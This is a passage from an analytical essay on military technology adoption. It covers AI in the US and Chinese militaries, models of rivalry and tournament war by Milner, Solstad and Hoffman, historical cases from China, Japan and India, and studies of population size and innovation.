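| Language models in the Chinese military | Tenders naming DeepSeek in 2025 | Experiments by military researchers | No reliable public evidence |
| Language models in the US military | Contracts of July 2025 | Several offices and commands | Open to about three million staff, but with no independent figures on use |
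| Image analysis and targeting in the US military | From 2017 | Large exercises | Several commands by 2025 |

So far, purchases and trials support Horowitz's fast scenario, with delays of months to perhaps two years between rivals. The last column fits Ding and Dafoe better, but it covers only a few years, and wartime secrecy could hide some routine use.

### Which uses need more than software

How soon a state can use a copied or purchased model depends on the task.

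| Use | What it needs besides a model | Organisational change |
|---|---|---|
| Translating and summarising documents | Secure computers | Small |
| Finding flaws in the military's own software | Access to the code and people to repair it | Small |
| Labelling drone video | Drones, and labelled images from the area | Small |
| Guiding a drone over the last few hundred metres | A camera, a small processor and images of likely targets | Moderate: pilots need training and rules for when to hand over |
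| Planning supply | Accurate records from every base | Moderate: officers must agree who can overrule the plan |
| Coordinating a battle | Linked sensors and weapons, secure communications and realistic exercises | Large: commanders must delegate decisions |
| Directing a swarm | Many cheap drones and radio links that survive jamming | Large: new units, training and doctrine |

The tasks in the first two rows come closest to needing only software, and a state could begin them within days of downloading an open-weight model. Intelligence agencies and staff officers already work with text, so they can check a translation or summary using methods they know.

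Cameras and data slow down the tasks in the middle. A model trained on photographs of Russian tanks in Ukrainian fields may do badly with other vehicles in a desert or a jungle, and a state that has not fought there may have few images to correct it. Dotterrer adds that a model that runs well in a Virginia data centre is useless to a unit whose field computers can't run it. Ships and forward bases often lose their connection, so engineers have to shrink each new model to run on smaller, lower-power machines on site, then test it again.

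To use AI for battle coordination and swarms, a military may need other things more than a better model. Horowitz notes that an autonomous version of the Reaper, an American armed drone that people fly remotely, would look the same from outside, because only the software would differ. A force that already had the drones, crews and communications could therefore switch quickly once its commanders trusted the software. They would have to build that trust through exercises, which can't fully reproduce an enemy trying to deceive the system. In 1940 France and Britain had tanks, radios and aircraft, as Germany did, but Germany had worked out how to use them together.

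## Whether rivalry among many states speeds adoption

Governments and armies more readily accept the disruption of a new technology when they fear a rival that already has it. A world of evenly matched states should therefore adopt new technologies faster than a world that one or two powers dominate. Milner and Solstad (2021), in *Technological Change and the International System*, found this pattern in two centuries of data. The histories of Europe, China, Japan and India only partly support this argument, because a single large state under threat has sometimes copied foreign weapons about as eagerly as competing states have.

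### Why a threatened ruler overrides opponents at home

New technologies usually harm somebody. Railways ruined canal owners and coach companies, and people who expect such losses can ask their government for bans, monopolies or safety rules that keep the new technology out. Milner and Solstad cite an estimate that lobbying accounts for half of the observed variation in how technologies spread. A ruler with no serious foreign enemy loses little by granting these requests, but one with a strong neighbour who grants them may lose a war. In 1931 Stalin warned that the Soviet Union was 50 to 100 years behind the advanced countries and would go under unless it caught up in ten.

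When a region has several states, an inventor also has several possible patrons. The Hungarian founder who cast Mehmed II's largest gun had first offered his services to the Byzantine emperor, who couldn't afford him.

Milner and Solstad model a government deciding how strongly to support a new technology. Firms that would lose from it offer the government money or votes to block it, and consumers offer support for letting it in. The country may then get into a dispute with another state. If one side is much stronger, the weaker one backs down, and if they are closely matched, they fight. If the government loses, everyone at home suffers, including the firms that opposed the technology.

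The technology is worth more to a country when states are closer in strength. Suppose it makes the country one point stronger. That takes the country past a tenth of its possible rivals if their strengths are spread evenly over 10 points, but only a fortieth if they are spread evenly over 40. The country's position therefore improves four times as much in the first case, and the firms that oppose the technology have more reason to give way.

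### An index of how concentrated power is

To test the model, Milner and Solstad needed a measure of how far a few states hold most of the world's power. They used the system concentration index, which starts from each state's share of six things: total population, urban population, soldiers, military spending, iron and steel production, and energy use. The average of the six is the state's share of world power, π. With n states, the index is:

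SYSCON = √[(Σπᵢ² − 1/n) / (1 − 1/n)]

The concentration index is 0 when all states are equally strong and 1 when one state has all the power. If four states hold 40%, 30%, 20% and 10% of the power, their squared shares add up to 0.30. Subtracting 1/4 and dividing by 3/4 gives 0.067, and the square root of that is 0.26.

| Shares of power in a four-state world | Index |
|---|---|
| 25%, 25%, 25%, 25% | 0 |
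| 40%, 30%, 20%, 10% | 0.26 |
| 45%, 45%, 5%, 5% | 0.46 |
| 70%, 10%, 10%, 10% | 0.60 |

The index measures how evenly states share power, which is different from political fragmentation. It is 0 whenever all states are equal, whether there are two or twenty. If one of four equal states splits in half, the world becomes more fragmented, but the index rises from 0 to 0.15 because the two new states are weaker than the other three. Adding many very weak states, as decolonisation did after 1945, also tends to raise it. Milner and Solstad therefore repeated their tests using the share of power held by the top four states, which doesn't depend on the number of weak states, and got similar results.

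### Two centuries of technology adoption

Milner and Solstad extended Comin and Hobijn's data to follow 20 technologies, from railways and telegrams to mobile phones and cash machines, in nearly 160 countries from 1820 to 2008. They measured adoption as the yearly growth in a country's use of a technology per person, which gave them 82,567 observations. A country can therefore have a high adoption rate many years after a technology first arrived. They stopped counting a technology once its use began to fall in the country that used it most, so that a decline in telegrams after the telephone arrived would not look like a failure to adopt.

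Across the period, use of a typical technology grew by 4.26% a year when system concentration was at its average of 0.28. When concentration was one standard deviation lower, at 0.24, expected growth was 5.6% a year. Use doubles in about 16 years at the first rate and about 12 at the second. This difference in growth is larger than those Milner and Solstad found for war, civil war or a similar change in how democratic a country was.

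The result is less certain than the number of observations suggests. Concentration has only one value a year for the whole world, so the test rests on 188 years, and neighbouring years are much alike. When Milner and Solstad averaged adoption across all countries and technologies, concentration alone accounted for about 40% of the year-to-year variation. The estimated effect shrank by about a third once they controlled for the worldwide spread of democracy, and slow changes that happen together over two centuries are difficult to separate.

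The effect also takes time. Milner and Solstad's *Online Appendix* includes a version of the model that allows for the previous year's adoption rate. It implies that a fall of one standard deviation in concentration adds only about a quarter of a percentage point in the first year. If concentration stays low, about half of the full effect arrives within three or four years.

Another measure in the appendix is a closer test of whether many rivals speed adoption. Milner and Solstad counted the possible coalitions of great powers that would hold at least half of all great-power resources but would fall below half if any member left. The count rises when there are more great powers, or when they are more equal. A higher count was associated with faster adoption in the country-level data, but in the worldwide averages the association disappeared after they controlled for the spread of democracy.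 The evidence that evenly shared power speeds adoption is therefore stronger than the evidence that having more strong rivals does.

### Whether rivalry causes the faster adoption

Adoption could instead change the balance of power, if poorer states grew stronger by building steelworks and power stations. Milner and Solstad tested for this with Granger causality, which checks whether one series' past values improve predictions of another beyond what the second series' own past provides. Concentration helped to predict later adoption over one to four years, but adoption did not help to predict later concentration. When they recalculated the concentration index without steel and energy, its most technological components, its relationship with adoption became slightly stronger.

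The test can't rule out some other change that affected power first and adoption a few years later. For instance, growing trade might enrich middling powers and then bring them foreign machines. Milner and Solstad control for war, form of government, income and population, among other things, but not for trade.

Some of Milner and Solstad's results also fit poorly with fear of attack as the cause. If fear of attack drove adoption, rivalry should have the most effect on technologies that help in a war. The relationship became about 20% stronger when they left out televisions and cash machines, which have little military use. But it became almost 40% stronger when they left out all transport other than railways, although trucks, ships and aircraft matter far more to an army. Leaving out communications weakened it by about as much. Nearby threats also had little effect. An unusually large rise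 in military spending by neighbours and great powers went with only a few tenths of a percentage point of extra growth.

Milner and Solstad also trace the decisions of one government, Sweden's. Its parliament had debated and rejected state money for railways for more than 25 years, and attempts to build them with private capital in the 1840s had failed. Earlier public works such as the Göta Canal had lost money, large landowners feared that industry would weaken their political power, and some opponents thought railways might spread cholera.

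The Crimean War broke out in October 1853 and dominated the Swedish parliamentary session that began the next month. Parliament soon agreed to large public investment in railways. Johan August Gripenstedt, who later secured the money as finance minister, compared railways to fortifications, and a naval engineer planned the main lines with defence in mind. By the early 1870s Sweden was spending almost 15% of government revenue on railway construction. Members of parliament had long known that railways could move troops, so a new discovery about their military use doesn't explain the timing.

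The Swedish case is good evidence that a threat can overcome domestic opposition. It is weaker evidence for a worldwide effect, because Russia, one of the combatants, was Sweden's neighbour, and Swedish politicians were probably thinking of the Russian fleet in the Baltic rather than the global distribution of power. System concentration also fell by only a third of a standard deviation between 1845 and 1853, which would predict less than half a percentage point of extra growth.

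### Hoffman's model of war as a tournament

Milner and Solstad explain why rulers let technology in, but not where better weapons come from. In *Why Did Europe Conquer the World?* (2015), the economic historian Philip Hoffman asks why Europeans ended up with the best gunpowder weapons when the Chinese had invented gunpowder. To answer this, he treats war as a tournament in which rulers spend heavily on a prize that only one of them can win.

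Two rulers want a prize worth P, which may be territory, trade or glory. To compete, each must first pay a fixed cost b for an army and the officials to supply it. Each then puts resources z into the war at a cost of c per unit. A ruler who can tax and borrow easily has a low c. His chance of winning is his share of all the resources in the war, so ruler 1 expects to gain:

P × z₁ / (z₁ + z₂) − c₁z₁ − b

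If only one ruler builds an army, he takes the prize without a fight. If both do, and each makes the best choice given what the other does, the total resources in the war come to P/(c₁ + c₂). Ruler 2, who has the higher costs, then expects a gain of P × [c₁/(c₁ + c₂)]² − b. He would rather stay out than accept a loss, so both rulers fight only if:

P ≥ b(1 + c₂/c₁)²

If two rulers have equal costs per unit, the prize has to be worth at least four times the fixed cost for both to fight. If ruler 2 pays three times as much per unit as ruler 1, the prize has to be worth at least 16 times the fixed cost. Rulers of similar strength will therefore fight over prizes that aren't worth contesting against a much stronger opponent.

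War produces better guns in this model because armies learn by using them. Hoffman treats each unit of resources as a chance to come across an improvement, whether in a barrel, a ship or the drill of a company of musketeers. As a simple example, suppose that each unit gives one trial, and that its quality is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100. The best of n trials then has an expected quality of 100n/(n + 1). For a prize of 12 and a fixed cost of 1, the results are:

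| Costs of the two rulers | Prize needed for war | Total resources used | Expected best improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 1 | 4 | 6 | 86 |
| 1 and 2 | 9 | 4 | 80 |
| 1 and 3 | 16 | None, because ruler 2 stays out | None |
| 3 and 3 | 4 | 2 | 67 |

The last pair of rulers goes to war as readily as the first, because that decision depends only on the ratio of their costs. But both rulers in the last pair find it expensive to raise money, so they use a third of the resources that the first pair uses and learn less.

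The model requires only two rulers, and most of the benefit of rivalry comes from having one well-matched opponent. By the same calculation, N equal rulers use total resources of P(N − 1)/(Nc), so going from two rulers to a very large number at most doubles the total. More rulers also require a larger prize, at least N² times the fixed cost. In the example, three equal rulers would use 8 units instead of 6, but a fourth could not join profitably.

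More spending also brings smaller gains as a technology matures. In the example, going from two trials to four adds 13 points, while going from four to six adds only 6. Hoffman therefore stresses that gunpowder weapons still had a lot of room for improvement in 1500, while centuries of use had left little to discover about bows. Rulers also had to be able to copy one another's improvements, so that the next war started with better military technology.

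### Europe's wars and its guns

Early modern Europe fits the model well. Its leading rulers were fairly evenly matched and were at war in most years of the sixteenth century. Kings won the glory, while their subjects paid most of the costs. By Hoffman's figures, the French government in 1776 collected about 60 grams of silver in tax per person and the English government about 180. China's collected about 8. (China's total revenue was still larger than either, because it had so many more people.)

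Hoffman measured the results in prices and rates of fire. Guns became cheaper relative to other manufactured goods. The number of effective shots per French infantryman grew by more than 1% a year between 1600 and 1750, when output per worker in most occupations barely grew. The flintlock replaced slower firing mechanisms, and the bayonet let musketeers defend themselves, so armies no longer needed pikemen.

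The basic design of the cannon changed much less. According to *Late Medieval Divergences* (2021), guns reached their classic form around the 1480s and largely kept it for the next three centuries. Most of the later gains from European warfare must therefore have come from cheaper manufacture, better drill, small arms and ships. Spending on war did improve weapons, but much of the improvement came from making better use of existing designs.

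### China in war and peace

The historian Tonio Andrade compared China with Europe over nine centuries in *The Gunpowder Age* (2016). He rejects the idea that Chinese culture was hostile to military innovation and argues that innovation rose and fell with the amount of fighting. Sempa, in a review also titled *The Gunpowder Age*, summarises the main periods:

| Period | Warfare | Chinese weapons compared with European ones |
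|---|---|---|
| After 1424 | Much less fighting in China, frequent wars in Europe | Behind by the late 1400s, when Europeans had longer and lighter guns |
| 1522 to the early 1700s | Wars with the Portuguese, Japanese, Dutch and Russians | About equal on land, behind in warships and fortresses |
| Mid-1700s to 1839 | Long peace in China, a century of major wars in Europe | Far behind by the Opium War of 1839–1842 |

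China recovered quickly after 1522. Its officers copied Portuguese guns, adapted them to Chinese manufacture and distributed them across the empire. They also revived drill and volley fire. In the 1660s, as Bookish.Asia's *The Gunpowder Age* recounts, the remaining forces of the fallen Ming dynasty besieged a Dutch fortress on Taiwan. They took it, though its European design helped the defenders hold out for about nine months.

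China was a single state during the Ming peace and for most of the first century of this recovery, including when it copied Portuguese guns. During the recovery, however, its government faced enemies with better weapons. Andrade's evidence therefore supports the argument about threat better than the argument about fragmentation, although wars among Europeans had improved Portugal's guns.

The amount of fighting alone can't explain why guns improved more in Europe than in China. Hoffman counts China at war in more than half of the years from 1500 to 1800, about as often as France or Britain. But nearly all of China's wars were against nomads, who had no city walls to knock down and could ride away from slow artillery. Chinese armies had good reasons to keep using cavalry and bows against them, so these wars did less to improve guns.

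By the Opium War, Britain also had industrial ironworking and an experimental science of gunnery. Wars may have given British officers a reason to use both, but many wars elsewhere produced neither. After its defeat, China built shipyards and an armoured steam fleet, yet Japan beat it in 1894–95. Andrade attributes that defeat to China's political institutions rather than its technology. In a review published by Reed College, the reviewer asks how this fits with a theory based on challenge and response, and why China did not develop a scientific tradition like Europe's. Andrade accepts that there were several causes, so his theory explains why China sought better weapons in some periods and neglected them in others, but not how well its efforts succeeded.

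### Japan before and after unification

Japan comes closer to a controlled comparison, because the same country went from division to unity within a lifetime. Rival lords were fighting across most of Japan when Portuguese travellers brought matchlock guns in 1543. Japanese smiths soon made their own. In 1575, guns helped decide the battle of Nagashino, and in the 1590s Japanese musketeers fought in Korea.

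The Tokugawa family won control of Japan in 1600 and eliminated its last serious rivals in 1615. Its government restricted gunmaking. Hunters and farmers kept many guns, contrary to a popular account that the Japanese gave them up, but gunsmiths were still making much the same matchlock in the 1840s. Hoffman's model predicts this lack of change when a ruler has no opponent able to challenge him.

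Japan's next burst of adoption also began under a single government. American warships arrived in 1853, and the shogun's officials were buying steamships within a few years. Internal rivalry also returned, as powerful lords in the south-west bought modern rifles and used them to overthrow the shogun in 1868. But the government that replaced him unified the country more tightly and adopted foreign weapons even faster. Unity had slowed adoption for two centuries because Japan faced little foreign threat, and it stopped doing so once the threat was obvious.

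### India's constant wars

Eighteenth-century India had many states and constant war. As Mughal power collapsed, the Marathas, Mysore, Hyderabad and others fought one another and the British and French trading companies. Indian rulers copied European methods quickly. In the 1780s the Maratha ruler Mahadji Shinde hired Benoît de Boigne, an officer from Savoy, to train infantry and organise artillery in the European style. A British army beat Maratha forces at Assaye in 1803 but suffered about 1,600 casualties, many of them from Maratha guns with skilled crews.

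Most of the new methods in these wars still came from Europe. The best-known exception is the iron-cased rocket, which Mysore's army used against the British and British engineers then copied. Hoffman attributes the shortage of other inventions to the rulers' high costs. Local notables kept much of the tax revenue, so rulers had trouble paying for large armies over long periods. Disputes over succession also made victory less valuable, since a ruler could lose his gains to his own relatives. India therefore resembles the two rulers with costs of 3 in the example, who fight often but learn less.

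The Indian case shows the difference between adoption and invention more clearly than the other cases do. Rivalry was enough to make Indian rulers want new weapons and hire people who knew how to use them. Inventing those weapons required money to keep experimenting, and probably also the industry and science that British armies could draw on. Rivalry alone may be enough to make a state adopt technology that it can buy or copy from abroad.

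### What the theories predict for AI

Two states lead in AI, and many others depend on them. Milner and Solstad's theory leads to different expectations for these smaller states than Hoffman's does, because the two theories concern different decisions.

In Hoffman's model, a state with much higher costs stays out of the contest. The United States has about seven times as much AI compute as China. If costs differed by the same factor, China would compete only if the prize were worth at least 64 times the fixed cost. China is competing, so either its government thinks the prize is enormous or the difference in chips overstates its disadvantage. The second explanation is likely, because China also has many engineers and a large electricity supply. A state with 1% of the world's AI compute would need a prize worth more than 5,000 times the fixed cost. On this reasoning, few governments would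 try to build frontier systems alone.

In Hoffman's model, a state that stays out loses only the prize. Milner and Solstad assume that a weak state can also suffer coercion or attack, so it has a reason to adopt technology it could never have invented. For example, a small state that fears its neighbour's AI-guided drones doesn't need the best model in the world. Their theory therefore predicts that rivalry between the United States and China will push many other governments to buy, rent or download AI, even if workers and firms that expect to lose from it object.

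Rivalry can speed adoption only if the technology is available. Milner and Solstad warn that their theory may apply less well to cutting-edge technology, such as chipmaking machines, and to technology closely tied to crucial military systems, such as missile guidance. When a few states hold most of the power, they can more easily agree to keep a technology from everyone else. They can afford to give up the income from selling it, and buyers have few other suppliers. Milner and Solstad think such restrictions were rare for the 20 technologies they studied, and that states often got around them. AI chips and models already faced restrictions within a few years of AI becoming commercially important.

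AI compute is also far more concentrated than world power has been. If the United States has 72% of AI compute, China 10% and 18 other states 1% each, the concentration index is about 0.71. The index for overall power stayed between 0.22 and 0.42 in Milner and Solstad's data. These two levels of concentration could have opposite effects on adoption, because overall power is spread widely enough to leave many governments feeling insecure, while the means of training advanced AI have so few owners that those owners can withhold them.

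History offers some support for the supply side of the argument. Britain's bans on exporting machinery failed in a Europe of many rival states, while the United States and the Soviet Union, though enemies, had more success when they cooperated to limit the spread of nuclear weapons. Part of that difference is due to how physically difficult it is to enrich uranium.

The United States and China, the two leaders in AI, have so far behaved more like competing sellers than like the nuclear superpowers. Milner and Solstad expect a state to gain most from selling technology to its rival's enemies. China supplied armed drones to states that the United States had refused, and Chinese companies publish the weights of near-frontier models. Withholding an American model therefore has limited effect on a government that would accept a slightly weaker Chinese one, unless China withholds its models too.

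Restricting chips requires much less cooperation between rivals. The United States and a few friendly governments, including Taiwan and the Netherlands, control most of the design and manufacture of advanced AI chips and the machines that make them. They can limit a third state's supply without China's agreement, as long as China has too few chips of its own to export many.

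## Whether larger populations and larger states adopt sooner

Regions in contact with many other people have tended to get better technology sooner than isolated ones. Large states have shown no similar advantage over small ones, at least in the longest historical record anyone has tested. Both can be true because people can learn from many others outside their own state.

### Why more people should mean more inventions

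An invention costs the same to make whether ten people use it or ten million. Kremer (1993), in *Population Growth and Technological Change*, builds a theory of economic history on this fact. If each person has the same small chance of inventing something useful, twice as many people will produce twice as many inventions, and everyone can use all of them:

dT/dt = kNT

In the equation dT/dt = kNT, T is the level of technology, N is the number of people who share it, and k is a constant for how inventive each person is. T appears on the right because inventors build on what already exists. Dividing both sides by T gives a growth rate of kN, so technology improves faster when more people share it.

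N need not be the population of a state. Suppose k is such that 100 million people improve their technology by 1% a year.

| Arrangement | People who share inventions | Growth of technology | Time to double |
|---|---|---|---|
| One state of 100 million | 100 million | 1% a year | About 70 years |
| Ten states of 10 million, open borders | 100 million | 1% a year | About 70 years |
| Ten states of 10 million, closed borders | 10 million each | 0.1% a year | About 700 years |

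Kremer's equation doesn't imply that populous countries advance faster, as long as technology can cross borders, however slowly. His example is Belgium, which had fewer people than Zaire (now the Democratic Republic of the Congo) but was much richer, because its schools and institutions let it use technology from elsewhere. A large population could even hold a country back if crowding makes people poorer and poorer people have less chance to do research.

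Nobody has a direct record of technology over a million years, so Kremer tested the theory on population. He assumes that before modern times, better technology mostly fed more people instead of making each person richer. Population should then have grown faster as it got larger, and it did. It grew by less than 0.001% a year before 10,000 BC, by 0.037% a year from then until the year 1, by 0.073% until 1600 and by about 2% in the 1960s. Growth has since slowed, which Kremer attributes to richer parents having fewer children.

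If technology had accelerated without help from population, because each invention makes the next one easier, fitting the same data would require its growth rate to rise about eightfold every time its level doubled. Kremer points out that nothing like this happened in the twentieth century.

### Regions that rising seas separated

Around 10,000 BC, melting ice flooded the land bridges that had joined the Old World, the Americas, Australia and Tasmania, and contact between them almost ended. Kremer assumes that the four regions started with similar technology and population density. If so, the regions with more land had more people and should have advanced faster.

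By 1500 the four regions ranked in technology in the same order as in land area. The Old World was ahead, followed by the Americas, which had cities and elaborate calendars. Mainland Australia came third, with people who lived by hunting and gathering, and Tasmania came last, with hunter-gatherers who lacked the mainland's boomerangs and spear-throwers. If population had no effect, the chance of getting this order would be 1 in 24. Kremer also set a constant in his model to match the Old World's population density, then used the model to predict the density of the other regions.

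| Region | Land area (million km²) | Estimated people per km² in 1500 | Predicted people per km² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old World | 84.0 | 4.85 | 4.85 (fitted) |
| Americas | 38.4 | 0.36 | 0.056 |
| Australia | 7.7 | 0.026 | 0.034 |
| Tasmania | 0.07 | 0.018–0.074 | 0.031 |

The model's predictions are fairly accurate for Australia and Tasmania, but its prediction for the Americas is less than a sixth of the estimated density. The 1 in 24 figure also leaves out every difference between the regions except size. The Old World had nearly all the large animals that people have domesticated, and American farmers had no ox or horse to pull a plough.

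Even the Tasmanian case is open to dispute. Kremer notes that Tasmanians lost the ability to make bone tools after the sea cut them off. But *Increasing population size can inhibit cumulative cultural evolution*, a 2019 paper, cites an archaeological review that argues against a general decline, because Tasmanians kept making more complex things such as stone tools, clothes and canoes.

### Ten thousand years of military technology

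Most states have had neighbours to copy. In *Rise of the war machines*, Turchin, Hoyer and colleagues (2021) tested whether population, contact or the size of the state best predicts which societies get better weapons. They used Seshat, a databank of historical and archaeological evidence, to follow 35 areas of about 100 by 100 kilometres, including the Paris Basin, Upper Egypt and the Valley of Oaxaca in Mexico. At each century mark they recorded which polity (any independent political unit, from a village to an empire) held each area. This gave them 373 polities over almost 10,000 years.

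The study gave each polity a single score based on which of 46 military technologies it had, covering metals, projectiles, hand weapons, armour, transport animals and fortifications. A technology counted only if the society used it on a significant scale, but it could be either invented there or copied. The score therefore comes closer to measuring adoption than a list of inventions would.

They then tried to predict each area's score from conditions a century earlier. In simplified form, their equation is:

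Yₜ = a + bYₜ₋₁ + cSₜ₋₁ + hLₜ₋₁ + g₁X₁ + g₂X₂ + … + ε

Y is the area's score. S combines the scores of other areas, giving more weight to nearby ones, and L does the same for areas with the same or related languages. Each X is a possible cause, also measured a century earlier, and ε is the error. The full version adds squared terms. Turchin and colleagues ran the regression with every combination of predictors and kept the combination that best balanced accuracy against simplicity.

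The measure of an area's contact with the rest of Eurasia was its closeness to the nearest point on the Silk Routes, the overland trade routes between China and the Mediterranean. The measure of a polity's size combined its population, its territory, the population of its largest settlement and the number of levels in its hierarchy. A separate measure covered government, infrastructure, information systems and money.

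| Predictor | Change in the score a century later |
|---|---|
| Iron and horse riding | +0.047 |
| World population | +0.039 |
| Scores of areas with related languages | +0.037 |
| Closeness to the Silk Routes | +0.027 |
| Farm yields | +0.020 |
| Size of the polity | No detectable effect |
| Sophistication of its government and institutions | No detectable effect |

Each figure is the change in the score, in standard deviations, when the predictor rises by one standard deviation. The figures look small because they cover a single century. An area that kept an advantage of 0.039 for a thousand years and lost none of the gains would end up with a score about 0.4 standard deviations higher.

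The best model accounted for 96% of the variation in scores, largely because most areas keep the weapons they have. Without the terms for an area's own past and its links to other areas, the other predictors accounted for 72%. The effect of farm yields was the least reliable and disappeared in some checks.

The score includes metals and animals, which overlap with iron and horse riding, so Turchin and colleagues repeated the analysis without those two groups and got essentially the same results. They think mounted archers spread other technologies by threatening farming societies, which responded with better armour, crossbows, walls and cavalry of their own. This agrees with Milner and Solstad's argument that threats make governments adopt new technologies.

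The size of an area's polity did not help Turchin and colleagues predict the area's weapons a century later, once they knew its present weapons and outside connections. In the alternative models that included size, its effect was slightly negative and less than one standard error from zero. Large polities still tended to have good weapons, and weapons scores were more closely related to size and institutions than to the calendar date. One likely reason is that good weapons helped rulers build large polities, as earlier work on cavalry suggests.

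Arabia shows how a region of small polities could keep up. Around 300 AD it adopted much of the military equipment found elsewhere in Eurasia, as trade through the Roman and Persian empires drew it into the Silk Route network. It did not become the centre of an empire until a few centuries later.

Sampling by century misses most of the delays that matter to a government. Suppose a large state adopts the musket in 1520 and a small one in 1580. Both have muskets by 1600, so the data show no difference, although the small state adopted them sixty years later. The result is therefore stronger evidence against a large, lasting advantage for big states than against a lead of a few decades.

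The evidence on world population is weaker than the table suggests. There is only one population figure per century, and population rose through most of the period along with many other things. Milner and Solstad's index of power concentration has the same weakness. Closeness to the Silk Routes varies between areas, so it is a better test of the effect of contact. But the routes ran through a belt of rival empires, so people living near them faced more enemies as well as encountering more ideas.

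Turchin and colleagues call their causal conclusions provisional. They did not separate invention from adoption, or copying from conquest by a better-armed neighbour. Their data also stop at the Industrial Revolution, before any weapon had a fixed cost comparable to that of a nuclear programme or an aircraft carrier. A small polity could buy chain mail for just a few soldiers, whereas a uranium enrichment plant requires a large minimum investment.

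### Islands and their fishing tools

Researchers can study the effect of population more closely on islands, because the sea limits how many people can learn from one another. Kline and Boyd (2010), in *Population size predicts technological complexity in Oceania*, compared the fishing and shellfish-gathering tools of ten Pacific island societies at about the time of early European contact. They counted the types of tool and scored each tool's complexity by its number of parts. In a column about the study, the writer Matt Ridley gives the examples of a stick for prying clams off a reef, which has one part, and a baited crab trap, which has 16.

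Societies with fewer people had fewer and simpler tools. Malekula, with about 1,100 people, had 13 types of tool, and Hawaii, with about 275,000, had 71. Hawaii had 250 times as many people but only about five and a half times as many types of tool. If the number of types rose steadily between these two extremes, each doubling of the population would increase it by about a quarter.

Small populations may have fewer tools partly because they forget more. Suppose one person in 500 knows how to make a certain trap, and each maker has a one-in-five chance of dying without training a successor. An island of 1,000 people has two makers, so it has a 4% chance of losing the skill in each generation. Even if the island always gets back to two makers after losing one, it has an 80% chance of losing the skill within 40 generations, or about a thousand years. An island of 100,000 people has 200 makers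 and almost no chance of losing it. Contact with other islands also helps, because people can relearn a lost skill from their neighbours.

Other studies of small societies disagree about how much population matters. *Population Size and Cultural Evolution in Nonindustrial Food-Producing Societies* reports that among 40 groups that grew or herded their food, population size accounted for 27% of the variation in the number of tools and 39% of the variation in their total number of parts. Hunter-gatherers seem to differ, as *Tool use as adaptation* describes research on North American groups in which tools became more elaborate where food supplies were riskier. *Population Size Does Not Predict Artifact Complexity* (Read, 2012) argues that even the Pacific data do not support the population theory. *Population size does not explain past changes in cultural complexity* (Vaesen, Collard and colleagues,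 2016) rejects the theory as an explanation of prehistoric change.

*Revisiting the Effect of Population Size on Cumulative Cultural Evolution* (Baldini, 2015) offers a possible reason for the mixed results. In its mathematical model, population size mainly affects how fast a society reaches its eventual level of skill, and has little effect on the level itself. The effect on speed is also small unless inventions are very rare. The number of people each learner can copy, and how accurately they copy, usually matter more.

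Having more people to copy doesn't always help. *Increasing population size can inhibit cumulative cultural evolution* reports an experiment in which people made paper planes after seeing earlier participants' designs. Flight distances improved from one generation to the next when each person saw one earlier design, but not when they saw two or four. People who saw more designs may have had too much to remember and so copied less selectively.

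### An experiment with partly separated groups

Full contact can also make everyone try the same thing. Derex and Boyd (2016) tested this in *Partial connectivity increases cultural accumulation within groups* with 144 students in Montpellier, in 24 groups of six. Each student had 72 attempts to develop a virtual medicine by combining three ingredients. Certain combinations unlocked a better ingredient, which could lead to another, along two lines of development, A and B. After the third discovery on either line, a student could progress only by combining it with the third discovery on the other.

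In half of the groups, every student saw the results of the other five after each attempt. Derex and Boyd split each of the other groups into three pairs, and for the first 36 attempts students saw only their partner's results. After that, students took turns visiting another pair for three attempts before returning to their own.

| Result | Fully connected groups (of 12) | Partly connected groups (of 12) |
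|---|---|---|
| Made the third discovery on line A | 6 | 11 |
| Made the third discovery on line B | 4 | 8 |
| Made both | 0 | 7 |

All seven groups that made both discoveries then combined them. The fully connected groups scored higher early on because a good result reached everyone at once. But once all their members were working on the same line of discovery, starting on the other meant accepting lower scores for a while, and they stopped exploring. On average, they produced their best medicine after only 35 attempts.

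Discoveries therefore spread better with full contact, but partial contact was better for making new ones. The second result depends on the design of the game, in which the best medicines required both lines. In an earlier experiment by Mason and Watts, which Derex and Boyd mention, players searched a map and could jump to any point on it, and the better-connected groups did better.

In the game, nobody could forget a discovery or fail to understand it. Outside the laboratory, small separate groups lose skills, so Derex and Boyd expect some middle level of contact to work best. Derex, Perreault and Boyd (2018) reach the same conclusion about population fragmentation in *Divide and conquer*. A region of separate states that still trade and exchange scholars might be close to that middle level, but six students are a poor model of six governments because the students had no reason to hide their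 results from one another and gave up nothing by copying.

The island studies and the experiments mostly measure how much a group invents and how much it retains. They provide little evidence about how long one state takes to copy another's ship or gun.

### What one large state gains and risks

China and western Europe can be used to compare one large state with many smaller ones on a similar amount of land. *Unified China and Divided Europe* (Ko, Koyama and Sng, 2018) puts the farming region of China at 2.8 million square kilometres and western Europe at slightly more than 2.5 million. Between AD 0 and 1800, a single authority ruled China for 1,008 years. Europe had 37 states in AD 600 and at least 114 in 1300.

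Ko and colleagues explain the difference by the direction of attack. China's main danger came from nomads on its northern frontier, and a large state could pay for one long defence more easily than several small states could. Europe faced smaller threats from several sides, which favoured separate local defences. They estimate that each additional nomadic attack per decade raised the long-run probability of Chinese unity by 6.3 to 8.3 percentage points. There were 2.5 attacks per decade on average.

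In Ko and colleagues' model, a unified China saves what rival states would have spent competing with one another. It can therefore tax its people less, and its population grows faster in peacetime. But it is more fragile, since a single collapse affects everyone, while Europeans in one state may escape a disaster in a neighbouring one. The death tolls of early wars are very uncertain, but among wars before 1750 with more than five million deaths, they count five in China and two in Europe. Most of the victims died of disease and hunger rather than in battle.

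The population estimates that Kremer used fit this account fairly well.

| Period | Change in China's population | Change in Europe's population | Main events |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1200–1300 | −25% | +36% | Mongol conquest of China |
| 1300–1400 | −6% | −24% | Black Death in Europe |
| 1400–1600 | +98% | +67% | Ming rule in China |
| 1600–1650 | −13% | +5% | Fall of the Ming; Thirty Years' War in Europe |
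| 1650–1800 | +136% | +71% | Qing rule in China |

China's population grew faster than Europe's during both of China's long periods of stable rule, and it shrank when Chinese governments fell. Plague caused Europe's worst century, and having many governments did not protect Europe from it.

Population growth and taxes are only indirect evidence about technology. Kremer's equation implies that a state gains inventors when its population doubles in peacetime and loses some of them when it collapses. Ko and colleagues cite theories that a unified state may benefit from scale in innovation, and others that separate states have more reason to innovate, as in Hoffman's model of war as a tournament. The geographer Jared Diamond argues that a single Chinese ruler could halt innovation throughout the country, while no European ruler could do so for the whole continent.

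The comparison also makes it harder to isolate the effect of size. If outside threats helped create the Chinese empire, China was often under threat when it was large. If it adopted foreign guns quickly at those times, historians can't easily tell whether its size or its enemies were responsible.

### Connected population and state size

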